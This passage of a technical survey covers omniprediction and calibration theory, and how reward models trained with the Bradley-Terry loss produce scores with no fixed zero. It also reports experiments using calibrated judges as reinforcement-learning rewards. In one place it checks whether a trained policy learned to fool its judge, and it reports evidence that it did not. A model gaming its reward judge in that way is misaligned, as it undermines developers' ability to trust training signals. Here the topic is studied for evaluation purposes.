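Training for a single known loss requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed excess loss over the best model in the class. Okoroafor and colleagues show that an omnipredictor needs about the same number. Their result covers all losses of bounded variation, including convex losses and bounded proper scoring rules.

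*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) adds subgroups. It describes a hospital where an intensive care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary all use the same risk scores, but each has different costs and a different group of patients. A panpredictor must do almost as well on each loss and group as the best model in the class for that loss and group.

They show that step calibration within each group, checked jointly against the competing models, is sufficient. Their algorithm treats training as a game. One player adjusts the predictor, and the other looks for the combination of group, cut-off and competing model where the predictor's errors are largest. The predictor passes when the second player can find only small errors.

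| Task | Samples needed | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for one loss | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Randomised omnipredictor or panpredictor | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Deterministic panpredictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |
| Earlier deterministic omnipredictor | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 |
| Omnipredictor from full calibration and multiaccuracy | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |

The last column omits constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class, any of which can make the true numbers much larger. The rows still differ markedly. In this theory, not knowing the users' costs requires almost no extra data.

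The most efficient results are for randomised predictors, which pick one of many trained predictors at random each time they score a case. The same message could then get different scores on different days, which a platform might find hard to explain to someone appealing a removal. Balakrishnan and colleagues also prefer deterministic predictors, other things being equal, and say nobody knows whether the extra factor of 1/ε is unavoidable.

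The guarantee is weaker for small groups. The tolerance for a group is ε divided by the square root of its share of the population, so a group with 1% of the cases has ten times the tolerance of the whole population. The number of groups matters much less, because the data required for a finite list of groups grows only with the logarithm of their number. Training a separate model for each group would require data in proportion to the number of groups.

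An omnipredictor can also be simple. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single linear score with one increasing curve is enough to match every linear model of bounded size on all matching losses at once. Matching losses are losses on raw scores whose gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome. An earlier method combined about 1/ε² linear scores, each with its own increasing curve. With K classes and d features, the number of linear scores required in the worst case is d or K − 1, whichever is smaller.

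This doesn't contradict the example with the rotating line, because Bateni and colleagues compare the predictor with models whose linear score is itself the action, not with classifiers that act when a linear score crosses a threshold. They prove that such a predictor exists and give a procedure for learning it that needs about 1/ε² examples for two or three classes. But the procedure searches through a large set of candidates, and they don't claim that it runs quickly in general. Its guarantee for finite samples doesn't cover log loss in its usual, unbounded form.

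### How much does the guarantee promise?

An omnipredictor's guarantee is only as strong as the class C it is compared against. If C contains only constants, the constant forecast of 0.2 from the first section is a perfect omnipredictor, even though it is nearly useless. A developer can strengthen the guarantee by choosing a richer class, but this takes more data and a better search method.

A predictor can stay within the tolerance ε and still cause serious failures for users with extreme thresholds. The earlier team with a threshold of 0.001 wrongly skipped half of all messages. If its two costs are scaled to add up to 1, each skipped message added a loss of only 0.009. A predictor with ε = 0.01 could therefore cause the same mistake and still count as an omnipredictor, even though the team's loss would be about ten times what it should be. Ruling this out requires a smaller ε, and therefore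 more data.

For the theory to apply, users' losses must also depend only on the action and the outcome, so a platform that considers it worse to block a hospital's messages than a shop's must treat hospitals as a separate group. The developer of a panpredictor must specify the groups, losses and competing models before training. The set of losses can be almost unlimited, but the guarantee doesn't cover groups that someone thinks of later.

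The basic definition also assumes that users decide about each case separately. A review team that can read only 500 messages a day has to compare each message's urgency with that of the others. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022) extends the definition to tasks with constraints, but allows the solution to violate the constraints slightly.

Most of the strong results are for yes-or-no outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) notes that many properties of the binary case fail when there are more than two classes. Bateni and colleagues cite a general method that needs about 1/ε^(K+1) samples for K classes. With ten categories of harmful content and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

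If the outcome is a quantity, such as demand for a product, one number per case no longer suffices. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* derives how many numbers describing the distribution a predictor must report for users to choose nearly the best action. For losses that change at a limited rate, the predictor needs about 1/ε numbers, where ε is the allowed error, or 100 numbers when ε = 0.01. If the losses are also convex, it needs only about 1/ε^(2/3), or roughly 22, ignoring logarithmic factors. This reduction matters because the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with how many numbers it predicts. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) shows that the amount of data required can grow only polynomially with 1/ε, even without convexity.

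All these guarantees assume that the label keeps its meaning and that the later cases come from the training population.

### Hullman's objection

Jessica Hullman objects that calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is for a particular decision. She imagines two equally well-calibrated predictors of a state with two dimensions. Each predicts a different dimension perfectly and provides no information about the other. Which predictor a user should prefer depends on the decision, and a user who needs the missing dimension cannot recover it from the scores.

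For example, one predictor might detect spam and the other might detect threats. A team that filters advertising would choose the first, and a team that alerts the police would choose the second. Comparing the predictors' calibration errors would not help either team choose.

In the same post, Hullman presents omniprediction as an answer to this problem. An omnipredictor has to be informative as well as calibrated, because it must match the best model in the class for every loss. If some model in the class uses a feature that helps with a user's decision, the omnipredictor cannot leave out that feature and still match that model.

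This answers the objection for a yes-or-no outcome and a class that contains the relevant models. The answer is less complete for her own example, because spam and threats together make four possible outcomes. A single predictor for both teams would need the multiclass theory, which requires much more data. An omnipredictor trained only on spam labels has no guarantee for threats.

Hullman also doubts that developers can achieve these guarantees in practice. Multicalibration seems to need a lot of data, and she asks what researchers should do when there are very many possible labels or features. She contrasts the theorists' enthusiasm with papers on medical risk prediction, some of which describe calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as utopian. That goal is stricter than multicalibration, which covers only a chosen collection of groups. The newer methods need less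 data in theory because they don't require full multicalibration, but that doesn't show they work well on medical records.

### Calibrating to a list of known decisions

A developer who knows some of the later decisions, but not which user will make them, can aim for less than omniprediction. Du, Ngo and Wu (2025), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, study pairs of predictors with nearly equal Brier scores that lead to different decisions. One of their examples has two equally common kinds of patient and a doctor who treats anyone with a predicted probability of illness above one half. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

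| | True probability | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second kind of patient | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | | 0.3125 | 0.3025 |
| Share of wrong decisions | | 50% | 100% |

Predictor 2 has the better Brier score but leads to the wrong decision for every patient. Reconcile, a method that repeatedly corrects one of two predictors where they disagree, would change Predictor 1 to match Predictor 2. This would improve Predictor 1's Brier score and remove the disagreement, but the doctor would make twice as many mistakes.

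Du and colleagues add a second step, in which they group the cases by the action that the scores recommend and correct the scores until each group's average score matches the observed frequency. They do this for each decision problem on a finite list. In the example, Predictor 2 recommends treatment only for the first kind of patient. These patients have an average score of 0.55, but none of them are ill. The correction would lower their score to 0 and raise the score of the untreated patients to 1.

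They report that, on real datasets, their method gave lower decision losses than earlier work, and the two predictors then led to the same action in almost every case. They compared it with other ways of correcting existing predictors, so the results don't show whether a developer should replace log loss.

### Omnipredictors against ordinary training

*Omnipredictors*, *Panprediction* and the papers by Okoroafor and colleagues and Bateni and colleagues, the main papers on omniprediction, present definitions, algorithms and proofs, but no experiments comparing an omnipredictor with a model trained on log loss. Hullman observes that this field has far fewer empirical results than other work on uncertainty in predictions. The theorems show that ordinary training can fail some users, but not how often this happens with real data and modern models.

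The difference may sometimes be small, because training with log loss provides part of what omniprediction requires. In logistic regression, the derivative of the average log loss with respect to the weight on a feature is the average of (q − y) times that feature. This derivative is zero for every feature at the minimum, so on the training data the model's errors are uncorrelated with every linear combination of its features, which is multiaccuracy for linear models. However, training does not ensure that a misspecified logistic regression is calibrated, and correcting its calibration afterwards can disturb the multiaccuracy.

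A developer can test an existing classifier for calibration and multiaccuracy on labelled cases held out from training. The calibration test adds up the errors, y − q, over all cases with scores below a threshold, and repeats this for several thresholds. The multiaccuracy test fits a simple model to the errors. If that model can predict them, the classifier isn't using information that some later user might need, and the developer can use the same model to improve the classifier.

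## What is a reward model's score a probability of?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers use it to train other language models and to choose among their responses. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response that a judge (a person or another AI system) preferred. The standard loss on such pairs is strictly proper, but only for the probability that the judge prefers one response over the other. People who later use the score often want the probability of a different event, such as the response being correct or safe.

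### Log loss on a single question

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the judge prefers A with probability

q = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the sigmoid of the score difference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the training loss by treating the judge's choice as the label in a yes-or-no classification task. The result is log loss, and it has the same form whichever response the judge chose:

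−log sigmoid(score of the preferred response − score of the other).

If judges prefer A with probability p, the expected loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability q equals p. The score difference is then log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9, this is log 9, or about 2.2. Applying the sigmoid to the difference gives back p, the probability that a judge chooses A.

The Bradley-Terry model can still be misspecified when there are more than two responses. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, the two score differences add up to 4.4, so the model must predict that A beats C with probability 0.988. Four responses have six pairwise probabilities, but the model derives all six from three score differences. Real judges' preferences may not fit this pattern, and the scores that minimize log loss are then a compromise between the pairwise probabilities.

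The reward model can also become overconfident. Many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so the observed frequency for each pair is 0 or 1, and a flexible model can keep reducing its training loss by widening the differences between scores. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as sensitive to noisy data and criticises it for treating every pair alike, regardless of the difference in quality.

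### A scale with no fixed zero

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the loss. For example, if response A scores 2.2 and response B scores 0, subtracting 2.2 from both gives 0 and −2.2, which still differ by 2.2.

| | Original scores | Shifted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.2 | 0 |
| Score of B | 0 | −2.2 |
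| Sigmoid of A's score | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid of B's score | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the judge prefers A to B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The sigmoid of a single score is the probability that a judge would prefer that response over an imaginary one with a score of zero. The training data doesn't determine how good the imaginary response is, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since judges only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its constants may not vary freely in practice, but the loss doesn't penalize differences between them.

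A formula can correct the scores of a classifier known to have been trained with focal loss or class weights, but it can't supply the constant missing from a reward model's scores, because two excellent responses can differ in score by the same amount as two dangerous ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and that uses such as blocking unsafe responses need an additional calibration step.

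Giving a reward model's scores a fixed zero requires data other than preference pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The probability that the judge prefers A to B is then the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Preference pairs alone still don't determine which ratings are good, because moving both distributions up by one rating, if there is room, leaves this probability unchanged. The method therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", each tied to a range of ratings. These labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. However, accuracy on preference pairs depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a poor test of whether the ratings have gained an absolute meaning.

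A language model asked to rate responses directly can have a similar problem, even though its scale has fixed ends. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 responses rated by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and by a stronger one, GPT-5. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.39, and 61% of the small model's ratings were exactly 0.85. When the small model gave two responses different ratings, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time.

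Sood concludes that the small model is better at comparing than at measuring. The evidence is weaker for responses to the same prompt, where the small model gave equal ratings in 23 of 49 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 agreements involved a system labelled "unhelpful" that lost every time. In the eight closer comparisons, the two models agreed four times. Sood also warns that pairwise win rates are not enough on their own for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

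### What a preference probability mixes together

Suppose judges choose A over B 70% of the time. The best score difference is then 0.85, whatever the reason for the split.

| Why judges choose A 70% of the time | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| 70% of judges always prefer A, and the rest always prefer B | Give different people different responses |
| Every judge finds the responses nearly equal and picks A slightly more often | Use either response |
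| A suits beginners, B suits experts, and 70% of the judges were beginners | Ask what the reader already knows |

The last row is a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Recording more about the judges may not remove it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. It proposes learning several reward functions instead of one, so that if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, about 70% of the functions score A higher. This preserves the disagreement without requiring the developer to know which group each annotator belongs to.

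The probability also doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other. Nearly every judge might prefer a response with a typo corrected, which gives a large score difference. If few judges notice that a response contains the wrong dose of a medicine, the difference between its score and that of a response with the right dose may be close to zero.

### Average win rates and expected utility

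Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved that when preferences depend on hidden context and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss rank the options by their average probability of winning (as summarised by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*). Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. It can differ from the ranking by expected utility, which depends on how much each person gains or loses.

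A reward model might score three responses to a question about a painkiller. Response A gives only the dose, B gives the dose and warns about an interaction with another drug, and C only tells the reader to ask a pharmacist. The model has no information about which judges take the other drug.

| Response | Value to the 60% who don't take the other drug | Value to the 40% who do | Expected utility |
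|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: dose and warning | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| C: ask a pharmacist | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If judges compare only A and B, and each picks the response that is better for them, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. But B has much higher expected utility, because it is only slightly worse than A for the majority and far better for everyone else.

Adding C to the comparisons gives B the highest score, although the judges' choices between A and B haven't changed. A beats C 60% of the time and B always beats C, which raises B's average win rate to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. The fitted scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The model has only two score differences to fit three probabilities, and it gets all three wrong. Here C happens to make the ranking match expected utility, but a different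 third response could have strengthened A's lead.

The Borda result also depends on how often each pair appears. When Shi and colleagues drew some pairs more often than others, even the order of the best-fitting scores differed from the Borda count's in 107 of 153 cases.

### Are reward models calibrated?

Datasets often list the preferred response first, which can distort calibration measurements on pairs. Suppose a reward model gives one response in each of 100 pairs a 0.7 probability of winning, and those responses win 70 times. If we score every pair from the winner's side, the outcome is always a win, so the predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 both look far too low. The ECE is then 0.42, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting each pair in both directions with opposite labels, which brings the ECE in the example to zero.

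Some published figures describe scores that the researchers have already adjusted. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.76% on a standard benchmark, but only after converting score differences into probabilities with two constants fitted to half of the benchmark's data.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses and one of them is correct. They left out a category that allows several correct answers. To get a probability for each response, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

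P(response i is best) = e^r(i) / (sum of e^r(j) over all four responses).

With scores of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0, the top response has a probability of 0.75. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change this. The paper's printed formula uses the raw scores instead of their exponentials, although the paper does use exponentials when it fits its own ranking models. With raw scores, the results would depend on each model's arbitrary constant, and negative scores could give probabilities below 0 or above 1. The comparison is meaningful only if the calculation included the exponentials.

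Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities for all four positions, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and calculated the ECE. Models with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a response can be partly safe or partly on topic, so confidence can track its quality, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

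A reward model can be calibrated or accurate without being both. A model that gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25 is calibrated but useless, like the constant forecast in the first section. Multiplying a good model's scores by ten preserves its accuracy but makes it badly overconfident.

The benchmark's labels also differ from the training data because they record which response is correct, not which one judges prefer. Suppose that for every pair in a set, 60% of judges prefer the correct response to a plausible wrong one, and a reward model predicts exactly that. The model is calibrated to judges' preferences, but the benchmark labels the correct response as better every time, so it would show an error of 0.4. A high ECE on RewardBench 2 can therefore come from a model that predicts judges' preferences poorly or from judges who make mistakes.

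A further gap appears when judges choose among several responses instead of two. In the painkiller example, 60% of judges rank A first, 40% rank B first and none rank C first. The Plackett-Luce formula applied to the fitted scores gives 38%, 51% and 11%. Thies and colleagues prove that a method can be perfectly calibrated on every pair and still give miscalibrated probabilities for which option comes first. On real rankings of films and political parties, they found that a method with well-calibrated pairwise probabilities became poorly calibrated once they converted its output to a Plackett-Luce model.

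### The same loss on predictions of outcomes

Shi and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry loss for training a model whose outputs people read as probabilities of real outcomes. Their predictor, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reads a description of a push that a robot arm might make and assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes.

In the simulation, the arm pushes a 4 cm cube towards a goal, past a protected object. An outcome combines the cube's final position (on the target, elsewhere on the table or off the table), whether there was contact with the protected object, and whether the cube dropped. The nine outcomes with contact or a drop count as hazards. For each layout and push, the researchers ran 80 simulations, one for every combination of four friction levels, four control delays and five small errors in the stated gap. An outcome's true probability is its share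 of these 80 runs.

They first trained the model directly on the true probabilities. On new layouts, its hazard probabilities were then wrong by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Next they continued the training with comparisons. For each one, a simulated judge looked at the outcome of one run and picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The loss was

−log [P(winner) / (P(winner) + P(loser))],

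which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the logarithm of each outcome's probability as its score. The arbitrary constant disappears because the 12 probabilities must add up to 1, but the loss still fits the chance of winning a comparison, and an outcome can win without ever happening.

In a simpler case, suppose a cube stops at 10 cm half the time and at 30 cm half the time, but never at 20 cm. The judge considers 20 cm closer than 10 cm when the cube stops at 30 cm, and closer than 30 cm when it stops at 10 cm. For any two positions, the judge therefore chooses each one half the time, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three positions have a probability of one third.

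The comparisons contain enough information to avoid this error. If we know the judge's rule, we know that 10 cm beats 20 cm only when the cube stops at 10 cm, so that position must have a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, 30 cm also has a probability of one half, so 20 cm has probability zero. Shi and colleagues built a second loss on this reasoning. It adds up the model's probabilities for all outcomes that would have led to the judge's answer, and takes the negative logarithm of the total. Its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities.

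They trained two copies of the model on identical comparisons, one with each loss. They used 213 conditions, each a layout with a particular push. The model was already accurate on these conditions, so a loss that rewards true probabilities had almost nothing to correct. They also trained a third copy with the second loss on outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions, to measure drift from continued training alone.

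The Bradley-Terry loss moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of a condition's 80 runs. In one condition, the predicted hazard probability rose to 36.7%, while the true value was 20.0%. With the loss that uses the judge's rule, or in the test for drift, such outcomes received at most 1.4 points.

More comparisons did not reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per condition and between 38 and 43 points with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss before training, and it places an average of 38 points on outcomes that never occur. Their calculation was also better at predicting which of these outcomes would gain probability than a forecast that flattened the original predictions by the same amount. The model's most likely outcome still matched the true one in about 94%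 of conditions, compared with 95% before training on the comparisons, so an evaluation that checked only the top prediction would have missed almost all of this error.

### What the error cost, and what a new threshold recovered

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers let the robot push only if the predicted hazard probability was at most 0.23. They had chosen this threshold for the original model, valuing a success at 1 and a hazard at −3. The table shows the results with 64 comparisons per condition. Where it gives two values, they come from repeated runs with different comparisons. A false reject is a push that the model rejects even though its true hazard probability is at most 0.23.

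| Further training | Points on outcomes that never occur | False rejects | Utility per 100 decisions, threshold 0.23 | Utility per 100 decisions, new threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.7% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 0.23 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | 39.0, 43.1 | 12.8%, 13.2% | 10.3, 10.3 | 13.4, 13.1 | 0.46, 0.42 |
| Loss that uses the judge's rule | 0.5, 0.6 | 1.7%, 1.5% | 13.4, 13.4 | 12.7, 13.3 | 0.18, 0.22 |
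| Log loss on the outcomes themselves | 0.4 | 2.0% | 13.5 | 13.4 | 0.25 |
| Model's own predictions | 1.1 | 5.9% | 12.0 | 13.5 | 0.31 |

At the old threshold, the Bradley-Terry model earned 3.2 less per 100 decisions than the model trained with the judge's rule, because it rejected many pushes that were safe enough. On conditions outside the training set, the shortfall was 1.3 to 1.8. The last row shows that continued training on a limited sample also lowers earnings, so the Bradley-Terry loss didn't cause the whole decline from the original model.

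Choosing a new threshold for each model removed the difference. The Bradley-Terry model still ranked conditions by risk about as well as the others, so raising its threshold from 0.23 to between 0.42 and 0.46 compensated for its inflated scores. But finding the new threshold required the true probabilities for a set of held-out layouts, and developers use comparisons when such data are scarce.

A new threshold also can't help when the robot must choose among several pushes in the same layout. In that case, the Bradley-Terry model's regret was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than that of the model trained with the judge's rule. The misplaced probability was spread unevenly over the pushes, so some looked worse than others for no good reason.

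Whether the error does harm depends on the penalties. When the penalty for a hazard rose from 3 to 9, the Bradley-Terry model did 5.1 to 6.0 points better than the model trained with the judge's rule, because its excessive caution prevented a few heavily penalized accidents. Both did worse than the original model, and with 1,024 comparisons per condition, the Bradley-Terry model's advantage was no longer consistent.

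The loss of utility also depends on which outcomes receive the misplaced probability. Four of the 12 outcomes are physically impossible, since they combine a drop below the table with a final position on it. All four count as hazards, and they received 17 to 21 points of the misplaced probability. Shi and colleagues removed these four outcomes and retrained. About 29 points still went to outcomes that never occurred, but the loss of utility averaged only 0.6 per 100 decisions over six runs, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. The regret in choosing among pushes was still 1.6 points higher.

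### How far the robot result reaches

The main experiment covers one simulated task, one small language model and one judge, which always follows the same rule without error. The original model was already inaccurate on layouts that varied the distance to the table's edge, so all the results concern layouts where contact is the main danger. The size of the shift depends somewhat on how finely the researchers sampled the hidden conditions. It was 34 to 37 points with 252 runs per condition instead of 80. The loss that avoided the shift requires the judge's exact rule, which no one has for human judges. The researchers didn't test that loss with an estimated rule.

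The experiment also contains no reward model. Someone who wants to know judges' preferences doesn't make this mistake by using a reward model that predicts them. The mathematics applies beyond robots, though, because the minimum of the loss depends only on the true probabilities, the choice of pairs and the judge's rule. Shi and colleagues note that their loss is a special case of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, but they didn't test that method in its usual form.

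They also didn't test whether comparisons can make the predicted probability of a hazard too low, though the example with three positions suggests this can happen. If stopping at 30 cm means hitting the protected object, the Bradley-Terry loss lowers that probability from one half to one third, and a robot that rejects pushes with a hazard probability above 0.4 would make a push it should reject.

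## What happens when reward scores are used for other decisions?

Developers also use reward scores to pick the best of several answers, filter training data, decide which cases need a stronger judge, and train other language models. These uses depend on different properties of the score, so a distortion that makes it useless for one may not matter for another.

| Use | What the score must provide | Changes to the score that do no harm |
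|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | Order within the prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning that divides by the group's spread | Relative gaps within the prompt | Adding a constant and rescaling, separately for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning that only subtracts the group's mean | Gaps in a unit that all prompts share | Adding a constant, separately for each prompt |
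| Filtering data with one cut-off | Order across prompts | One increasing transformation for all prompts, if the cut-off moves with it |
| Routing hard cases to a stronger judge, or abstaining | Order across cases by how likely the judge is to be wrong | The same, if labelled cases are available to set the cut-off |
| Decisions by expected cost | The probability of the outcome that matters | None |

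### Order is not enough for a cut-off

Decision models answer a multiple-choice question about a text by giving a probability for each option, without generating any text. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a product qualified if its price plus shipping was below 500.84 kronor. The total was 500.83 in one version and 500.85 in the other. Perplexity's decision model gave the first a 0.86 probability of qualifying and the second 0.84. That order is correct, but a user with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept both. Across 2,400 pairs, the model ordered 92.3% correctly but gave the right answer for both cases in only 74.1%. Zhuang and colleagues work at StartLux, which develops competing decision models.

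Routing also needs scores that are comparable across cases, though not necessarily probabilities. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had one of two decision models judge every case and sent the least confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive judge. He chose the cut-offs on separate labelled cases. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction, sending 17% of cases to Opus gave the same 91.7% accuracy as sending all of them. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to check whether an answer is correct, sending 60% gave 92.3%, compared with 94.4% when Opus judged every case. Routing worked less well with a smaller decision model, whose confidence predicted its mistakes less well.

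The number of decimal places in a probability can matter when a team makes decisions by expected cost. Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe, returns probabilities in steps of 0.01. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the lowest is 0.01, and none of 2.4 million answers had a probability of zero. A team that acts whenever the probability is above 0.001 would therefore act on every case.

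### What reinforcement learning cancels

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. As *SpeCal* (2026) sets out, the standard version subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

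advantage = (r − mean) / spread.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose we replace every reward r for a prompt with b + k·r, where k is positive. Subtracting the new mean, b + k·mean, removes b and leaves k·(r − mean). The spread is also k times as large, so dividing by it removes k and leaves the advantage unchanged.

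| Rewards for four answers | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 5.9, 5.7, 5.3, 5.1 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 9, 7, 3, 1 | 4, 2, −2, −4 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

A reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt is therefore harmless in both versions. But as the last row shows, dividing by the spread gives four answers with nearly equal scores as much influence on training as four with clearly different scores. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves out the division because its reward varies continuously and the division can amplify small differences.

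Without the division, the scale of the scores determines how much each prompt counts, and calibrated probabilities put all prompts in the same unit. With or without the division, a nonlinear transformation still has an effect. For example, raw scores of 6, 2 and 0 have gaps of 4 and 2. The sigmoid turns them into 0.998, 0.88 and 0.5, with gaps of 0.12 and 0.38, so the gap that was larger is now smaller.

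### Training on a judge's probability

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a calibrated judge that never sees the correct answer can train a policy as well as an answer key can. Their judge, FxAI-DM, is a decision model that adds a trained output layer to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. It estimates the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two options, and average the results, because judges tend to favour an option for its position. They then correct the probability with two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and keep these constants fixed during training.

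The policy was a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. It trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. Agnihotri and Kapoor subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the spread. They compared five conditions, which differed only in the reward:

- The calibrated probability from FxAI-DM.
- A "softmax judge", which is the same 27-billion-parameter base model with the same prompt, averaging and calibration procedure. Its probability comes from how likely the model is to write each option's letter next.
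- The answer key, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- A random reward of 0 or 1.
- No training.

The random reward is an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when rewards are random. The test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems, with four attempts at each.

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
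|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 3.35 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 |

On the hardest level of MATH500, training with FxAI-DM as the reward raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.7%. Training with a random reward produced a gain within the noise, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the improvement. The results of training with FxAI-DM and with the answer key were statistically indistinguishable, with a 95% interval for the difference from 1.75 points in the answer key's favour to 1.50 points in FxAI-DM's.

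Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked the judges' probabilities against the answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy produced in each run. FxAI-DM had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the softmax judge. FxAI-DM's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the average reward should have risen relative to accuracy.

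Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with FxAI-DM finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the softmax judge (interval −0.5 to 3.1), after being slightly behind at 50 steps. One reason is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could usefully compare them. In groups with exactly one right answer, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the softmax judge 52.3%.

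The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. No run used FxAI-DM's uncorrected probabilities, so the gain might come mostly from how well the judge ranks answers. Part of the gain may also come from a large judge teaching a small policy. Each condition had a single run, using one policy and only mathematics. No condition used an ordinary reward model as the reward.

### An ordinary reward model as a judge of correctness

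FxAI-DM was compared on fixed data with Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs. On a set of answers from other language models, the sigmoid of Skywork-Reward-V2's raw score predicted that 90% would be correct, but only 47% were. This error occurs because the raw score has no fixed zero point, as described in the previous section.

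Calibrating the reward model with 100 labelled answers reduced its ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. Its Brier score was still 0.217, compared with 0.184 for FxAI-DM with the same labels and about 0.249 for a constant forecast of 0.47. Most of the remaining gap between the two models is in refinement, which is how well their scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time with the reward model and 81% with FxAI-DM.

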